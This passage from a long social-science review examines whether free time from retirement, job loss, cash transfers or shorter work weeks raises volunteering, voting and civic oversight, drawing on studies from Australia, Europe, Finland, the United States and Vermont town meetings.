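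A question about volunteering in the next trial might not settle whether a shorter week increases it, though it would cost little to add. Going by Qvist's Danish figures on volunteering in the past month, working eight fewer hours a week would raise the share of workers who volunteer by about 2.4 percentage points. A simple comparison would need about 4,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 22.4 percent. Fan and colleagues had fewer than 3,000 on the shorter week and fewer than 300 in the comparison group. Interviewing the same people before and after would reduce the number needed, but six months leaves little time to join a committee, and many associations elect officers only once a year.

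## Retirement

Retirement frees a whole working week and gives people years to take up something new. The strongest evidence that free time increases civic participation comes from studies of retirement that use pension age as an instrumental variable to separate the effect of retiring from the effects of illness and other reasons people stop work.

### Australians at pension age

*Integration or Isolation?* (Atalay, Staneva and Zhu, 2026) applied this method to 9,171 Australians aged 50 to 75, who answered questions about their social and civic lives up to five times between 2006 and 2022. Most Australian retirees live mainly on the Age Pension. It pays no more to people who claim it late, so many stop work when they qualify. The government has raised the pension age in steps, from 65 for men and 60 for women to 67 for both. Some women could therefore claim the pension at 63, while women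 born a few years later had to wait longer. This difference helps separate the effect of the pension from the effect of growing older.

Survey respondents reported how often they did twelve things, from "never" to "very often". Some were social, such as chatting with neighbours and seeing relatives. Others were civic, such as serving on the committee of a club or charity. Three concerned politics: taking part in a union, a party or a group for or against something; contacting a local politician or councillor about an issue; and talking about current affairs. Each answer scored between one and six points, so totals could range from 12 to 72.

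Atalay and colleagues compared each person with themselves at other interviews and estimated that reaching pension age raised the chance of being retired by 14 percentage points, beyond the gradual rise that comes with age. Their results imply that the average activity score also rose at pension age, by about 0.066 standard deviations. If all of that rise came from the extra retirements, retiring raises the score by about 0.475 standard deviations (0.066 divided by 0.138, the unrounded increase in retirement).

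That is a large effect, about four points on the scale, which is equivalent to moving up one step on four of the twelve questions. It would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 68th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.72. The estimate was 0.40 for men and 0.62 for women.

Atalay and colleagues also measured trust by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "most people you meet keep their word". Retirement had no detectable effect on the answers, but the estimate was a rise in trust of 0.19 standard deviations, and the margin of error included a fairly large increase. The study is therefore better evidence that retirees did more with other people than that their trust in other people stayed the same.

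### Why the estimate is seven times larger with the instrument

When Atalay and colleagues compared people before and after retirement without using pension age, they found a rise of only 0.07 standard deviations. Part of the gap between this figure and the larger estimate based on pension age probably comes from the reasons people retire. A man who leaves work after a stroke gains as much time as one who leaves to draw his pension, but he may be unable to sit through a meeting. The smaller figure averages over both men, while the pension-age estimate excludes the man who had the stroke because reaching pension age did not cause him to retire.

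The larger figure applies only to people who retire when they reach pension age and would have kept working if the age had been higher, about 14 percent of the sample. They are more likely than other older Australians to be single, to be immigrants and to have no university degree, and less likely to have a long-term health condition. People who had ever received government income support were more than four times as likely to belong to this group as people who never had, so the gain was not limited to well-off professionals.

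Reaching pension age could also affect people's social lives without causing them to retire. Someone who stopped work at 60 and lived on savings may go out more or give more to charity (one of the twelve items) once their pension starts at 67. Because reaching pension age changes the retirement status of so few people, the calculation multiplies any such effect by about seven. If the pension itself raised the average score by 0.03 standard deviations, it would account for nearly half of the 0.475.

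Atalay and colleagues formally tested the method's assumptions and found no violation, though such tests can catch only some violations. They also found that scores did not rise unusually fast in the three years before pension age, as they might have if people had started preparing for retirement. When they limited the comparison to people within about seven years of pension age, the estimate was 0.48. Retirement therefore probably raised activity in this group, but the size of the rise is less certain.

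### Volunteering in Europe and the United States

The same approach gives similar results in other countries. Eibich, Lorenti and Mosca (2022), in *Does retirement affect voluntary work provision?*, used surveys of about 82,000 people aged 50 to 79 and found that retirement raised the share who volunteered by 4 to 20 percentage points. The rise was generally 10 to 20 points in England, Ireland and the United States, while in continental Europe it was 5 to 10 points for men and 7 to 13 for women. The table shows where the effect was clear, along with the share of each sample, retired or not, who did any volunteering.

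| Place | Any volunteering | Effect of retirement on men | Effect of retirement on women |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38% | Rise in both occasional and frequent volunteering | Rise |
| England | 40% | Rise, mainly in weekly volunteering | Rise, mainly in weekly volunteering |
| Ireland | 61% | Rise, mainly in weekly volunteering | No clear effect |
| Denmark and Sweden | 24% | Smaller rise | Rise |
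| Central Europe | 22% | Smaller rise | Rise |
| Italy and Spain | 11% | No clear effect | Rise |

Some of these results are less certain than others. The method's assumptions did not pass the test for English women or for Americans retiring at 62, the earliest age for Social Security benefits. The American estimate grew when Eibich and colleagues used only the later threshold of 65, so including 62 had not inflated it. But the estimates for men in continental Europe shrank and lost statistical significance with other adjustments for age.

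In England, Ireland and the Nordic countries, most of the increase came from people who already volunteered. Among English men who had volunteered at the previous interview, retirement raised the share volunteering every week by about 42 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. It made no clear difference among men who had not. This matches the French finding that the 35-hour week led existing members of associations to do more. In Central and Southern Europe, retirement mainly brought in new volunteers.

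Eibich and colleagues also found signs that shared free time matters, as Rose argues. In the United States and in Northern and Central Europe, people volunteered much more when both partners had retired. One partner's retirement alone seemed to reduce volunteering. Couples may prefer to volunteer together, or a retired husband may spend his days on chores so that his wife has less to do after work. Automation that freed only one partner from work might do little for civic life.

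Among women, and among men in Central Europe, the effects appeared only in those retired for at least three years. If civic habits generally take that long to form, the six-month trials and the French surveys taken a year or two after working hours fell may have ended too early to detect them. But the evidence on timing is thin. In Australia, Atalay and colleagues found that activity rose with years in retirement only when they assumed that each extra year adds less than the one before.

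### Smaller effects within the same person

Studies that follow people into retirement without using pension age find smaller changes. *Is Transition to Retirement Associated With Volunteering?* (Hämäläinen, Tanskanen and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,200 people in 19 European countries who retired between two interviews. It measured volunteering on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (almost daily). Retirement raised the average by 0.13, equivalent to about one person in eight moving up one step.

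The rise depended on people's other resources. It was 0.19 among the most educated quarter but only 0.04 among the least educated, too small to distinguish from zero. There was also no clear rise among people in poor or fair health or in the poorer countries, such as Poland, Hungary and Portugal. The resource model predicts roughly this pattern, since participation requires more than time. The pattern is harder to reconcile with the Australian result, where the gain was large in a group with relatively little education. Health may explain some of the difference, because people who retire on reaching pension age are often healthy enough to have kept working.

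Retiring raised volunteering by about as much among grandparents as among other people, although grandparents volunteered less both before and after retirement. Among people who kept doing some paid work, Hämäläinen and colleagues found that the gain shrank by about 0.01 for each weekly hour worked. At that rate, someone who retired but still worked thirty hours a week would volunteer no more than before. This suggests that working hours matter as well as the change of status.

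Everyone in that European sample retired, so the study lacks a comparison with people of the same age who stayed in work. *So now what?*, a Dutch study by van den Bogaard, Henkens and Kalmijn, includes one. It found that workers who retired between two interviews volunteered more often and joined more organisations than workers who did not retire. But some retirees may already have been planning to do more, and retired at a time that suited those plans. The pension-age studies are designed to address this problem.

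### More time or more generosity

Retirees might volunteer more because they have more time or because they have become more willing to help. Georganas, Laliotis and Velias (2022) tried to separate these explanations in *The Best is Yet to Come*. Using surveys from 22 European countries and each country's early retirement age, they found that retirement raised the probability of volunteering by around 10 percent. They then telephoned 255 Greeks, some retired and some not, in the spring and autumn of 2020.

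Participants could earn up to five euros by counting the vowels in spoken words, and they chose in advance whether to keep the money or give it to a relative or a charity. The task was deliberately dull so that nobody would do it for company or enjoyment. Participants also had a one in a hundred chance of winning 200 euros and had to say beforehand how they would divide the prize. Retirees were more generous with the prize. Spare time should not affect that decision, so Georganas and colleagues concluded that retirement had changed people's preferences as well as their schedules.

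If the researchers are right, a shorter working week might increase volunteering less than the retirement studies suggest, because it would free time without making people more generous. But the experiment only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. The sample was small, participants were recruited through social media, acquaintances and pharmacies, and the first interviews took place during Greece's first coronavirus lockdown. A pensioner with a secure income may have found it easier to give away a prize than a waiter whose restaurant had just closed.

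The time involved is also modest, even where the effects look large. According to official figures quoted by Georganas and colleagues, Britons over 65 averaged 13.4 minutes a day of formal volunteering, compared with 6 minutes for people aged 25 to 34. If retirement explained the whole gap, it would add about 52 minutes a week, or 2.5 percent of a 35-hour working week. That is close to the conversion shares from American diaries and Danish surveys. Someone who starts helping at a charity shop for an hour a week moves far up a survey scale but still spends almost all of the freed time on other things.

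### Politics after retirement

Volunteering is weak evidence of political participation. In the American survey that Eibich and colleagues used, for example, the question covered work for "religious, educational, health-related, or other charitable organizations". The Australian study by Atalay and colleagues has more direct evidence. They combined two of their political items, one on activity in unions, parties or campaigning groups and one on contact with local politicians, into a separate index. They grouped talking about current affairs with social ties instead. Retirement raised the political index by 0.55 standard deviations among women. Among men the estimate was 0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

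The result for women is the best evidence so far that freed time can increase political participation. It fits the German finding that a longer working week reduced interest in politics almost only among women. If work leaves women less time for politics than it leaves men, women have more to gain when they stop working. The result for men may be weak partly because the survey grouped union involvement with other political activities. Men who leave their jobs often leave their unions too, which could hide a rise in their other political activity.

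The evidence for women comes from a single two-item index in one country, and applies only to the roughly 12 percent of older women whose retirement depended on pension age. The closest measure of oversight in any of these studies is contacting a councillor, which a resident may do to question a contract but also to ask for a parking permit. In the European surveys used by Georganas and colleagues, people who had not retired were more likely than retirees to be active citizens. This raw comparison between people of different ages does not show that retirement makes people less active, but it does not support the Australian finding either.

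The evidence on voting is less hopeful. *Public Sector Employment and Voter Turnout* (Geys and Sørensen, 2022) followed the same people through four Norwegian elections from 2013 to 2019, using registers of who voted. Local public employees were 1 to 3 percentage points more likely to vote than private-sector employees, especially if they lived in the municipality that employed them. This difference largely disappeared when they retired.

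This suggests that their jobs had been encouraging municipal workers to vote. They help to elect their own employer, and they may hear more about local affairs at work. Retirement removes both reasons to vote. The finding concerns the gap between two groups of workers, so it does not show whether retirement raises or lowers turnout in general. But it does show that people can lose a motive for taking part just as they gain the time, as the theory that work produces participants implies.

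A pension also brings money, which could encourage people to vote either by making life easier or by giving them a benefit to defend. *When habit prevails* (2026) tests this with a reform in Illinois that raised retirees' benefits by 36 percent. The study covers 93,000 public employees and twelve elections, and uses a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The larger pensions had no effect on turnout, even among people with low incomes. An earlier conference version, *Pension Benefits and Electoral Participation* by Ganslmeier, Klymak and Vlandas, reported no effect in the short or long term, and no difference between supporters of different parties.

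Older people tend to vote out of habit, so their turnout may be the hardest to raise. The result covers only voting, and it does not rule out an effect of income on younger people who vote less regularly. A better pension might still pay for the bus fare to a council meeting. Older people are prominent at many local meetings, which suggests that something about later life leads them to attend.

### Would people retire into politics at forty?

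Retirees differ from most of the people whose work automation might reduce. They usually know years ahead when they will stop working, so they can arrange voluntary roles in advance. Their pension replaces part of their wages. A 40-year-old without a job may avoid neighbours who would ask why they are not at work, but a 67-year-old is unlikely to be asked. Retirees have also had decades to build up friendships, skills and memberships. In England and Ireland, the extra volunteering after retirement came mainly from people who already volunteered.

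Whether people choose to retire probably matters most. The large Australian effect is for people who retired when a pension made it attractive, while the figure of 0.07 includes people forced out by illness or redundancy. The larger figure would be the better guide if automation allowed people to retire early on a secure income, but even the smaller one could be too high if automation only removed their jobs.

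Younger people have the advantage of better health, and poor health seems to cancel much of the benefit of retirement. But they are more likely to have children at home, who would take up some of their free time. Charities also might not have enough useful work for everyone if many more adults were free on weekdays. They can find it for retirees partly because most other adults are busy then.

A four-day week avoids several of these problems, but it frees only eight hours a week, a fifth as much time as retirement. If the effect on volunteering were proportional to the hours, a rise of 4 to 20 percentage points at retirement would shrink to about 1 to 4 points. Qvist's Danish figures imply 2.4 points for the same eight hours. It is encouraging that such different studies agree, but the effect may not be proportional. People may need several free days before they take on a demanding role,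 or they may do most of what they want to do with the first one.

Turkey may offer a way to test how younger people respond to retirement. A 1992 law let women retire at 38 and men at 44 if they met certain conditions. *Impact of Early Retirement Incentives on Labor Supply* (Asik, 2018) used these ages to study how much people worked. Researchers could use the same thresholds to examine whether people who retired in their thirties and forties joined more associations, went to more public meetings or contacted officials more often. However, many might have taken another job and so gained a pension but little free time.

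## Job loss and cash payments

Most retirees keep a secure income, so studies of retirement cannot show how much income matters. Comparing job loss with unconditional cash payments helps separate the effects of time and money. If lack of time keeps people out of public life, the unemployed should be unusually active. If the obstacle is lack of money, cash payments should raise participation even when working hours barely change.

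### Marienthal

The best-known study of free time without money was done in Marienthal, a village south-east of Vienna that lost its textile factory in 1929. Two years later, about three-quarters of its families were living on unemployment payments, and incomes averaged a quarter of normal wages. Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, suggested studying the village to find out whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary, as Marcus recounts in *Austria*. Ten psychologists spent about 120 working days there from late 1931, and Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel reported the results in *Marienthal* (1933).

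The researchers hid at a window above the main street around noon and counted how often people stopped. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of 32 women. They also timed people who kept moving. More than half of the men they timed walked at two miles an hour, while most of the women walked at three. The women had lost their factory jobs too, but housework still filled their days.

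Villagers also wrote down what they did in each hour of a day, an early form of time diary. The men could remember very little. They listed five-minute tasks as taking an hour, and one man wrote for the end of his morning only that midday had come round in the meantime. Because the hourly entries were unreliable, the researchers classified each half-day by its main activity. The table shows the results for 100 men.

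| Main activity | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting at home, going for walks, standing in the street | 35 | 41 |
| Cards, chess and talk at the Workmen's Club | 14 | 16 |
| Small household jobs and inactivity | 31 | 21 |
| Larger household jobs, such as chopping wood | 12 | 15 |
| Looking after children | 6 | 5 |
| Everything else | 2 | 2 |

The last row includes the few men who still held political posts, so politics was the main activity in at most 2% of half-days. For contrast, Jahoda and colleagues printed the time sheet of a Viennese metalworker who still had his job. After a full shift, he read the paper, fetched his children from the playground and went to a party meeting at eight in the evening.

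Public work of the kind Herzog hopes for did not flourish either. The village park, once a source of local pride, had grown wild although almost everyone had time to look after it. Library loans fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for loans and added more books. The local branch of the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members between 1927 and 1931, and the German nationalists' gymnastics club lost half.

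Poverty cannot fully explain these losses, because the organisations cut their fees for unemployed members to almost nothing. The Social Democrats' main daily, a serious political paper, lost 60 percent of its subscribers between 1927 and 1930, even though it offered the unemployed a special price of four groschen. A more entertaining paper with the same politics cost ten groschen and lost only 27 percent. Meanwhile, the party's cremation society grew by 19 percent, because membership spared families the cost of a funeral.

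Villagers did report on each other more often. They sent the authorities anonymous letters accusing neighbours of working while they drew relief. The number of accusations rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of the 28 proved unfounded. This use of free time did nothing to hold the officials who ran the relief system to account.

The study has no comparison village, and some of the decline may have other causes. Many of the glee club's members, for example, were office staff who left when the factory closed. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, argues that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins. The researchers had a stake in the socialist movement whose decline they described. But the loan records and membership lists do not depend on their interpretation, and nearly all of them show a decline.

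Money seemed to affect how well families coped. Families the researchers classed as "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, counting children as fractions of an adult. Those in despair or apathy had between 19 and 25. Free time probably differed much less between these groups, since few people in the village had work. However, entitlement to relief eventually ran out, so some of the poorest families may also have been unemployed the longest.

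### Job loss since Marienthal

In *Bowling Alone or Bowling at All?*, Lars Kunze and Nicolai Suppa (2017) used the German Socio-Economic Panel to follow the same people before and after they lost a job. They focused particularly on people whose whole workplace had closed, because an employer may choose to dismiss a withdrawn or unwell worker, but a closure affects everyone. Unemployment reduced social participation, and for some activities the reduction lasted. Kunze and Suppa attributed part of the effect to social norms and poor job prospects.

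*Unemployment and Social Exclusion* (Pohlan, 2019) compared Germans who lost their jobs with similar people who kept them. A year later, those who had lost their jobs felt less integrated into society. This measures a feeling, and people can feel excluded while still running a club. But the finding makes it less likely that unemployed people stay away from public life because they have found other things they would rather do.

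Atalay and colleagues found that Australians became more active when they stopped work at pension age, even though they gained about as much free time as someone who is laid off. So when people withdraw after losing a job, the cause must be something other than the sudden gain in free time, such as poverty, shame or the constant search for work.

Noguchi and Lewis used American survey data to score people's involvement in civic groups from 0 to 6. Unemployed people scored 0.48 points lower than full-time workers, but only 0.21 points lower than full-time workers with similar income, education, health and family circumstances. More than half of the gap is therefore associated with differences in these characteristics. But some of these differences existed before people lost their jobs, so the comparison does not show that restoring their incomes would close half of the gap.

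The unemployed also vote less. In the areas covered by *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024), 36 percent of unemployed people voted in Finland's 2017 municipal elections, compared with 63 percent of people in work. Differences in education explain some of the gap, but a gap of 27 percentage points in favour of the people with less free time is hard to reconcile with the idea that lack of time is the main reason people don't vote.

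Aguiar and colleagues found a small civic gain when they compared American states during the recession. That gain could be consistent with the results above, because a state's average includes many people who kept their jobs and worked shorter hours. These workers could have become slightly more active while the unemployed withdrew.

### When hardship mobilises people

Marienthal supports only one of the two possible answers to Bauer's question. Jahoda and colleagues were struck by the contrast between the village's calm and the intensifying political conflict in Germany. In the United States, unemployed people were organising too. *Poor People's Movements* (1977), by Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, describes how they marched, resisted evictions and crowded into relief offices to demand help. This was a form of oversight, since they confronted the officials who decided who got relief,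 and in many places they won concessions.

Piven and Cloward argue that people usually blame themselves for being poor, but protest when hardship becomes so widespread that they see it as an injustice. *Beyond Opportunity Costs* (2020), by Selim Erdem Aytaç, Eli Rau and Susan Stokes, supports a similar argument about voting. Using large surveys and an experiment with unemployed Americans, they found that unemployment lowers turnout, but by less when the unemployment rate is high. At such times, opposition candidates have a reason to blame the government. Their messages make unemployed voters angry, and anger tends to spur people to act. When few people are out of work, campaigns ignore the subject, and depression and self-blame keep the unemployed from voting.

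High unemployment may also mobilise people who still have jobs. In *Employment, Wages, and Voter Turnout* (2013), Kerwin Charles and Melvin Stephens found in American county records that turnout in elections for governor fell when employment and wages rose, while turnout in presidential elections did not change. They argue that busy people have less time to follow politics, and that this matters more in state elections than in presidential ones, which people hear about anyway. This is among the better evidence that time affects voting. But the data cover whole counties, so they cannot show whether the extra voters in a slump had lost their jobs, were working shorter hours or were worried about losing their jobs.

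Marienthal shows that shared hardship is not enough to make people politically active. Almost everyone there was in the same position, yet party rivalries became milder. The factory had closed, so workers had no employer left to strike against, and the village council could not reopen it. People out of work seem most likely to act when they blame someone they can put pressure on and an organisation gives them a way to do it. If automation removed many jobs at once, unemployed voters might therefore be angrier and more active than today's unemployed. They would probably focus on jobs and incomes, and might take no more interest than before in a council's accounts or a police force's conduct.

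### A thousand dollars a month

Cash experiments test what happens when people have more money and some choice over their hours. The largest recent American one, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Two non-profit organisations ran the programme in and around Dallas and Chicago, including some rural counties. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, and a year of the larger payments was worth 40 percent of that. Because researchers assigned the larger payment at random, differences between the groups should be due to the money.

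Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. The share of recipients in the labour force was 4.1 percentage points lower. Participants recorded their days in a phone app and answered questions adapted from the American Time Use Survey. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small changes in the time people spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or improving themselves.

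Cash was an expensive way to free time. Recipients gained one to two hours a week for themselves, or roughly four to nine a month, so each hour went with $115 to $230 in payments. They spent most of the money on food, rent and other things they needed or wanted, as one would expect of people on low incomes. If they had used their extra time as Americans used the work hours they lost around the Great Recession, they would have added only one or two minutes a week of religion and volunteering, too little for any survey to detect. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether money raises participation, but not of what people would do with a free day.

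*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman et al., 2024) found that cash payments had no effect on political participation or engagement. Better-off Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the results rule out an effect on turnout as large as that pattern would predict. Trust in government, polarisation and support for democracy did not change either. Recipients felt slightly warmer towards some politicians, perhaps because they were in a better mood. There was also some evidence that they came to see work as more important, the opposite of what "post-work" writers might expect.

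This result is stronger because the researchers checked voting against official records. Earlier studies of income and turnout disagree with one another, and in *Making Unequal Democracy Work*, Schafer and colleagues (2021) suspect this is partly because survey respondents misreport both income and turnout. The result is a serious problem for the resource model's claim that money enables people to participate. Much of the association between income and voting probably reflects things that a monthly payment does not change, such as education and upbringing.

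The interviews help explain why so little changed. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* draws on five rounds of them, in which almost all recipients said the money had not affected their political involvement. People who avoided politics most often said they found it divisive or had lost faith in it, though some said they lacked the time, energy or social contacts to learn more. A few became more active for reasons unrelated to the cash. One woman made a friend while volunteering at a health clinic, and the friend took her to political events she had never expected to attend.

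Her story fits Herzog's hope that people who meet through community service will be drawn into politics, and the view of Verba and his colleagues that people need someone to ask them. But it is one case, and by her account the payments had nothing to do with the friendship.

Cash payments may take longer than three years to have an effect, and may affect children more than their parents. In *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, Akee, Costello and colleagues (2018) studied unconditional payments to Native American families from casino profits. The payments did not change how often parents voted, but children from poorer families were more likely to vote as adults if their households had received the money. If this holds more widely, a basic income could raise participation a generation later by changing how children grow up, which would have little to do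 with anyone's free time.

### Why voting rose in Finland

Finland's basic income experiment had a different result, although it gave most people hardly any extra money. The government chose 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 at random and paid them €560 a month from January 2017 to December 2018. This was about what they would have received in unemployment benefit after tax, but they kept it if they found a job or stopped looking for one. The control group was about 173,000 other claimants who stayed on the ordinary benefit. Nobody could refuse to take part, so keen volunteers cannot have distorted the results.

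Hirvonen and colleagues matched the participants to electronic voting records from the municipal elections of April 2017. The records covered 655 of the recipients. Turnout was 36 percent in the control group and 2.9 percentage points higher among recipients. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 6 points, so the average effect is uncertain.

The evidence is stronger for people who vote only sometimes. The researchers used age, education and other characteristics to predict how likely each person was to vote, then looked separately at the middle half. Turnout in this group rose by 6.5 percentage points, while the basic income had no detectable effect on the quarters least and most likely to vote. In the 2019 parliamentary election, a few months after the payments ended, the middle group's turnout was still 4.9 points higher. By 2021 the estimate had fallen to 3.3 points,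 which could be due to chance.

Extra time probably doesn't explain the higher turnout. In the first year, recipients spent an average of 97 days in job-seekers' programmes, compared with 110 in the control group, and both groups made about the same effort to find work. Extra money is also an unlikely explanation. Only recipients who found jobs became better off, since they received the basic income on top of their wages, and there was no sign that their turnout rose, while turnout was 5.4 points higher among recipients who spent most of 2017 unemployed. However, the difference between these two groups is too uncertain to rule out extra money.

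Hirvonen and colleagues think that removing the conditions changed how people saw the state and their place in it. In a survey near the end of the experiment, recipients reported 0.17 standard deviations more trust in parliament than the control group. They also trusted other people more and were more likely to feel that they could influence social issues. Only 28 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the control group answered, so people who were pleased with the experiment may be overrepresented in the survey, though not in the voting records.

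The table compares what changed for people in each situation.

| | Free time | Income | State supervision | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Large rise | Large fall | Often more, as a condition of benefits | Usually lower, less so when unemployment is high |
| American cash payments | Up one to two hours a week | Payment worth 40% of household income | Little change | No detectable change |
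| Finnish basic income | Little change | Little change for most | Less | Up about 3 points |

The source and terms of the payments explain the turnout results more plausibly than a lack of money does. If money were the main constraint, the American payments should have raised turnout more than the Finnish ones did. Finns on unemployment benefit had to satisfy an employment office or risk losing the money, and the experiment removed that threat. The Americans received a gift from a charity, so they had no reason to think differently about government. OpenResearch similarly suggests that the state payments in earlier studies influenced politics because people credited the government for them.

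Other evidence on this explanation is mixed. Hirvonen and colleagues cite studies in which public payments to residents of Alaska and to poor people in Brazil raised turnout, but those studies compare whole states or towns, so other local changes could have contributed. The larger public pensions in Illinois also came from government, and they had no effect on turnout. However, they went to older people with settled voting habits, and only the amount of the payment changed, not its conditions.

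Differences between the countries could also help explain the different results. Finland registers voters automatically, while many Americans have to register first, so a slight increase in willingness to vote is more likely to raise turnout in Finland. Claiming benefits carries little stigma in Finland. The American recipients may have had more urgent uses for money and attention. The voting data include only 655 Finnish recipients, so the difference between the two experiments may be partly due to chance.

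### Can a basic income pay for citizenship?

Noguchi and Lewis, writing before any of these results, argued that it could be an advantage if a basic income led people to work less, as its critics complain it would. When a resident spends a Saturday repairing a playground, other families benefit without paying, so she has too little incentive to do it. Economists call such a benefit a *positive externality* and often recommend subsidising whatever produces it. A basic income would in effect subsidise free time, and if people used that time for civic activity, the public benefits could outweigh the loss of paid work. Noguchi and Lewis had particular hopes for low-paid workers with two jobs, who might be able to give one up.

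The American experiment supports the first half of this argument, since people with a guaranteed income did work less. The second half fails mainly because the effect is too small. In the survey that Noguchi and Lewis analysed, part-time workers volunteered only 2.6 more times a year than similar full-time workers. If part-timers worked twenty hours a week less, and the effect is proportional, working one or two hours less a week would lead someone to volunteer one extra time every four to eight years.

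The subsidy is also poorly targeted at civic activity. If about 2 percent of freed time goes to religion and volunteering, as the American diaries suggest, each extra hour of these activities would correspond to roughly $6,000 to $12,000 in payments. This estimate is crude, and it isn't an argument against giving money to poor people, who have many other good reasons to want it. But it suggests that a government seeking more civic activity should fund it another way.

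Noguchi and Lewis could fairly answer that an experiment with 1,000 people differs from a basic income. Recipients' friends and colleagues were still at work, so the payments created little of the shared free time that associations need. The payments also lasted only three years, and few people would give up a secure job for temporary income. If everyone received a permanent income, employers might offer more part-time jobs and people might think differently about how much they ought to work. These are good reasons to expect a larger fall in working hours, but not to expect people to spend a larger share of the freed time on civic life.

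In *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996), the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a more targeted scheme, in which the state would pay people who were working, studying, caring for someone, looking for work or volunteering. This would reward civic activity directly, much as ancient Athens paid citizens to serve on juries. But officials would have to check that people were really volunteering, and Finland's experience suggests that freeing claimants from such checks may be what makes them more willing to vote.

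Carole Pateman, the theorist of workplace participation, argues in *Democratizing Citizenship* (2004) that a basic income should be a right of citizenship, like the vote, because it would make people more independent. A nurse who could afford to lose her job would be freer to report that her hospital was concealing deaths, and a tenant who did not depend on a caseworker's goodwill could complain about the housing office. Her argument does not depend on people working fewer hours, and it connects cash to public oversight more closely than the argument about free time does, because people who find wrongdoing often have something to lose by exposing it.

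The Finnish results are consistent with Pateman's view, because people voted more when an office had less power over their income. But ballots are secret, so higher turnout shows little about whether people would be more willing to criticise an employer or an official in public. The American researchers measured political participation in general and found no increase. Neither experiment was designed to find the rare person who finds evidence of wrongdoing and must decide whether to speak up.

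## Who turns up when citizens are invited

People who discover that something is wrong need somewhere to raise it, such as a town meeting, planning hearing or citizens' assembly. These bodies invite either everybody or a random sample, so taking part doesn't depend on being asked by a friend. Their attendance records show how many people accept, and how attendance responds to changes in meeting times and formats helps to show how many of the others stay away for lack of time.

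### A working Tuesday in Vermont

In many Vermont towns, the voters act as the legislature for one day a year. On or around the first Tuesday in March, they gather in a school or a firehouse to elect officers, debate the budget and vote on it. Between 1970 and 1998, Frank Bryan, a political scientist at the University of Vermont, sent students to 1,435 of these meetings to count attendance several times at each. *What If We Held a Democracy; Would Anyone Come?*, a draft chapter of his book *Real Democracy*, reports that attendance at the average meeting peaked at 20.5 percent of registered voters, or about 137 people, and that 44 people spoke. About 60 percent of eligible voters in these towns voted in elections held around the same time.

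The average conceals very large differences, as four meetings in 1992 show.

| Town | Start of meeting | Share of registered voters who came |
|---|---|---|
| Athens | Tuesday, 10 a.m. | 58% |
| Newark | Tuesday, 10 a.m. | 49% |
| Hinesburg | Monday, 7 p.m. | 6% |
| Shelburne | Monday, 7.34 p.m. | 3% |

If lack of time were the main obstacle, the order should be closer to the reverse. Newark's meeting took up most of a working day, and Bryan notes that people in Newark and Athens were more likely to have jobs that made it hard to take the day off. About 19 percent of adults over 25 in those two towns had a college degree, compared with 41 percent in Hinesburg and Shelburne, so the resource model would also seem to predict the wrong order. But these figures compare towns, and within Newark the better educated may still have been more likely to come.

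Attendance depends most on the size of the town. In towns of fewer than 1,000 people, every 100 extra residents added about eleven people to the meeting. In towns of 1,000 to 2,000 they added about five, and in larger towns only one. Town size accounts for 42 to 58 percent of the variation in the share of voters attending, depending on the type of curve fitted, according to *Participation by Meeting Size*, a set of results from Bryan's project. One vote is more likely to decide the outcome in a small town, and people there probably notice which neighbours stayed at home.

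Across the whole sample, evening meetings drew slightly fewer people than daytime meetings, even after allowing for town size. Bad weather made little difference to attendance during the day but was associated with somewhat lower attendance at night.

In 1995 Jericho, a well-off town near Burlington, moved its meeting from Tuesday to Saturday, when most people are off work. Attendance had averaged 190 at the four earlier meetings in Bryan's sample. At the Saturday meetings it was 119, then 116, then 85, and then 31 in 1998, less than 1 percent of registered voters. Those present voted to go back to Tuesday. One resident noted that the Saturday fell in the school holidays, when many families were away. Julie Rose's argument for shared free time implies that a day everyone has off is good for holding a meeting, but people can also use that day for other things, such as skiing.

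One town's experience could be bad luck, but attendance was also falling elsewhere. Vermont Public's *As Attendance Declines, Communities Search for Ways to Boost Town Meeting* (2015) put attendance at 11 percent of registered voters and reported that it had kept falling even though towns had tried meeting on evenings and Saturdays. An article in the newspaper Seven Days reported that attendance had dropped to that level in 1999. Either way, free time did not fall by a comparable amount. The University of Vermont's counts for 2019 include attendance of 19.7 percent in Pittsfield, 2.8 percent in Jericho and 0.9 percent in Williston.

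Some explanations for the decline do involve time. According to another article in Seven Days, more Vermonters now work outside the town where they live, which makes weekday meetings hard to attend, and town clerks widely agree that most of those who come are of retirement age. This is what one would expect if free time mattered, but older people also made up most of the attendance when more people worked nearby. Sas Carey, a young newcomer to Newark, took notes at the town's 1967 meeting and estimated that about three-quarters of those present were over 50.

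Attendance may also depend on what the meeting can decide. John McClaughry, who has presided over the town meeting in Kirby for half a century, told Seven Days that the state had taken over so many decisions about welfare, land and schools that towns had little of substance to discuss. In 2017 about 80 people came to his meeting, twice the usual number, although nobody in Kirby had been given a shorter working week. The newspaper reported speculation that Donald Trump's presidency was reviving interest in town meetings generally. Even so, the larger crowd approved a $1.5 million school budget without debate, so higher attendance does not necessarily lead to closer oversight.

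### The last hour of the meeting

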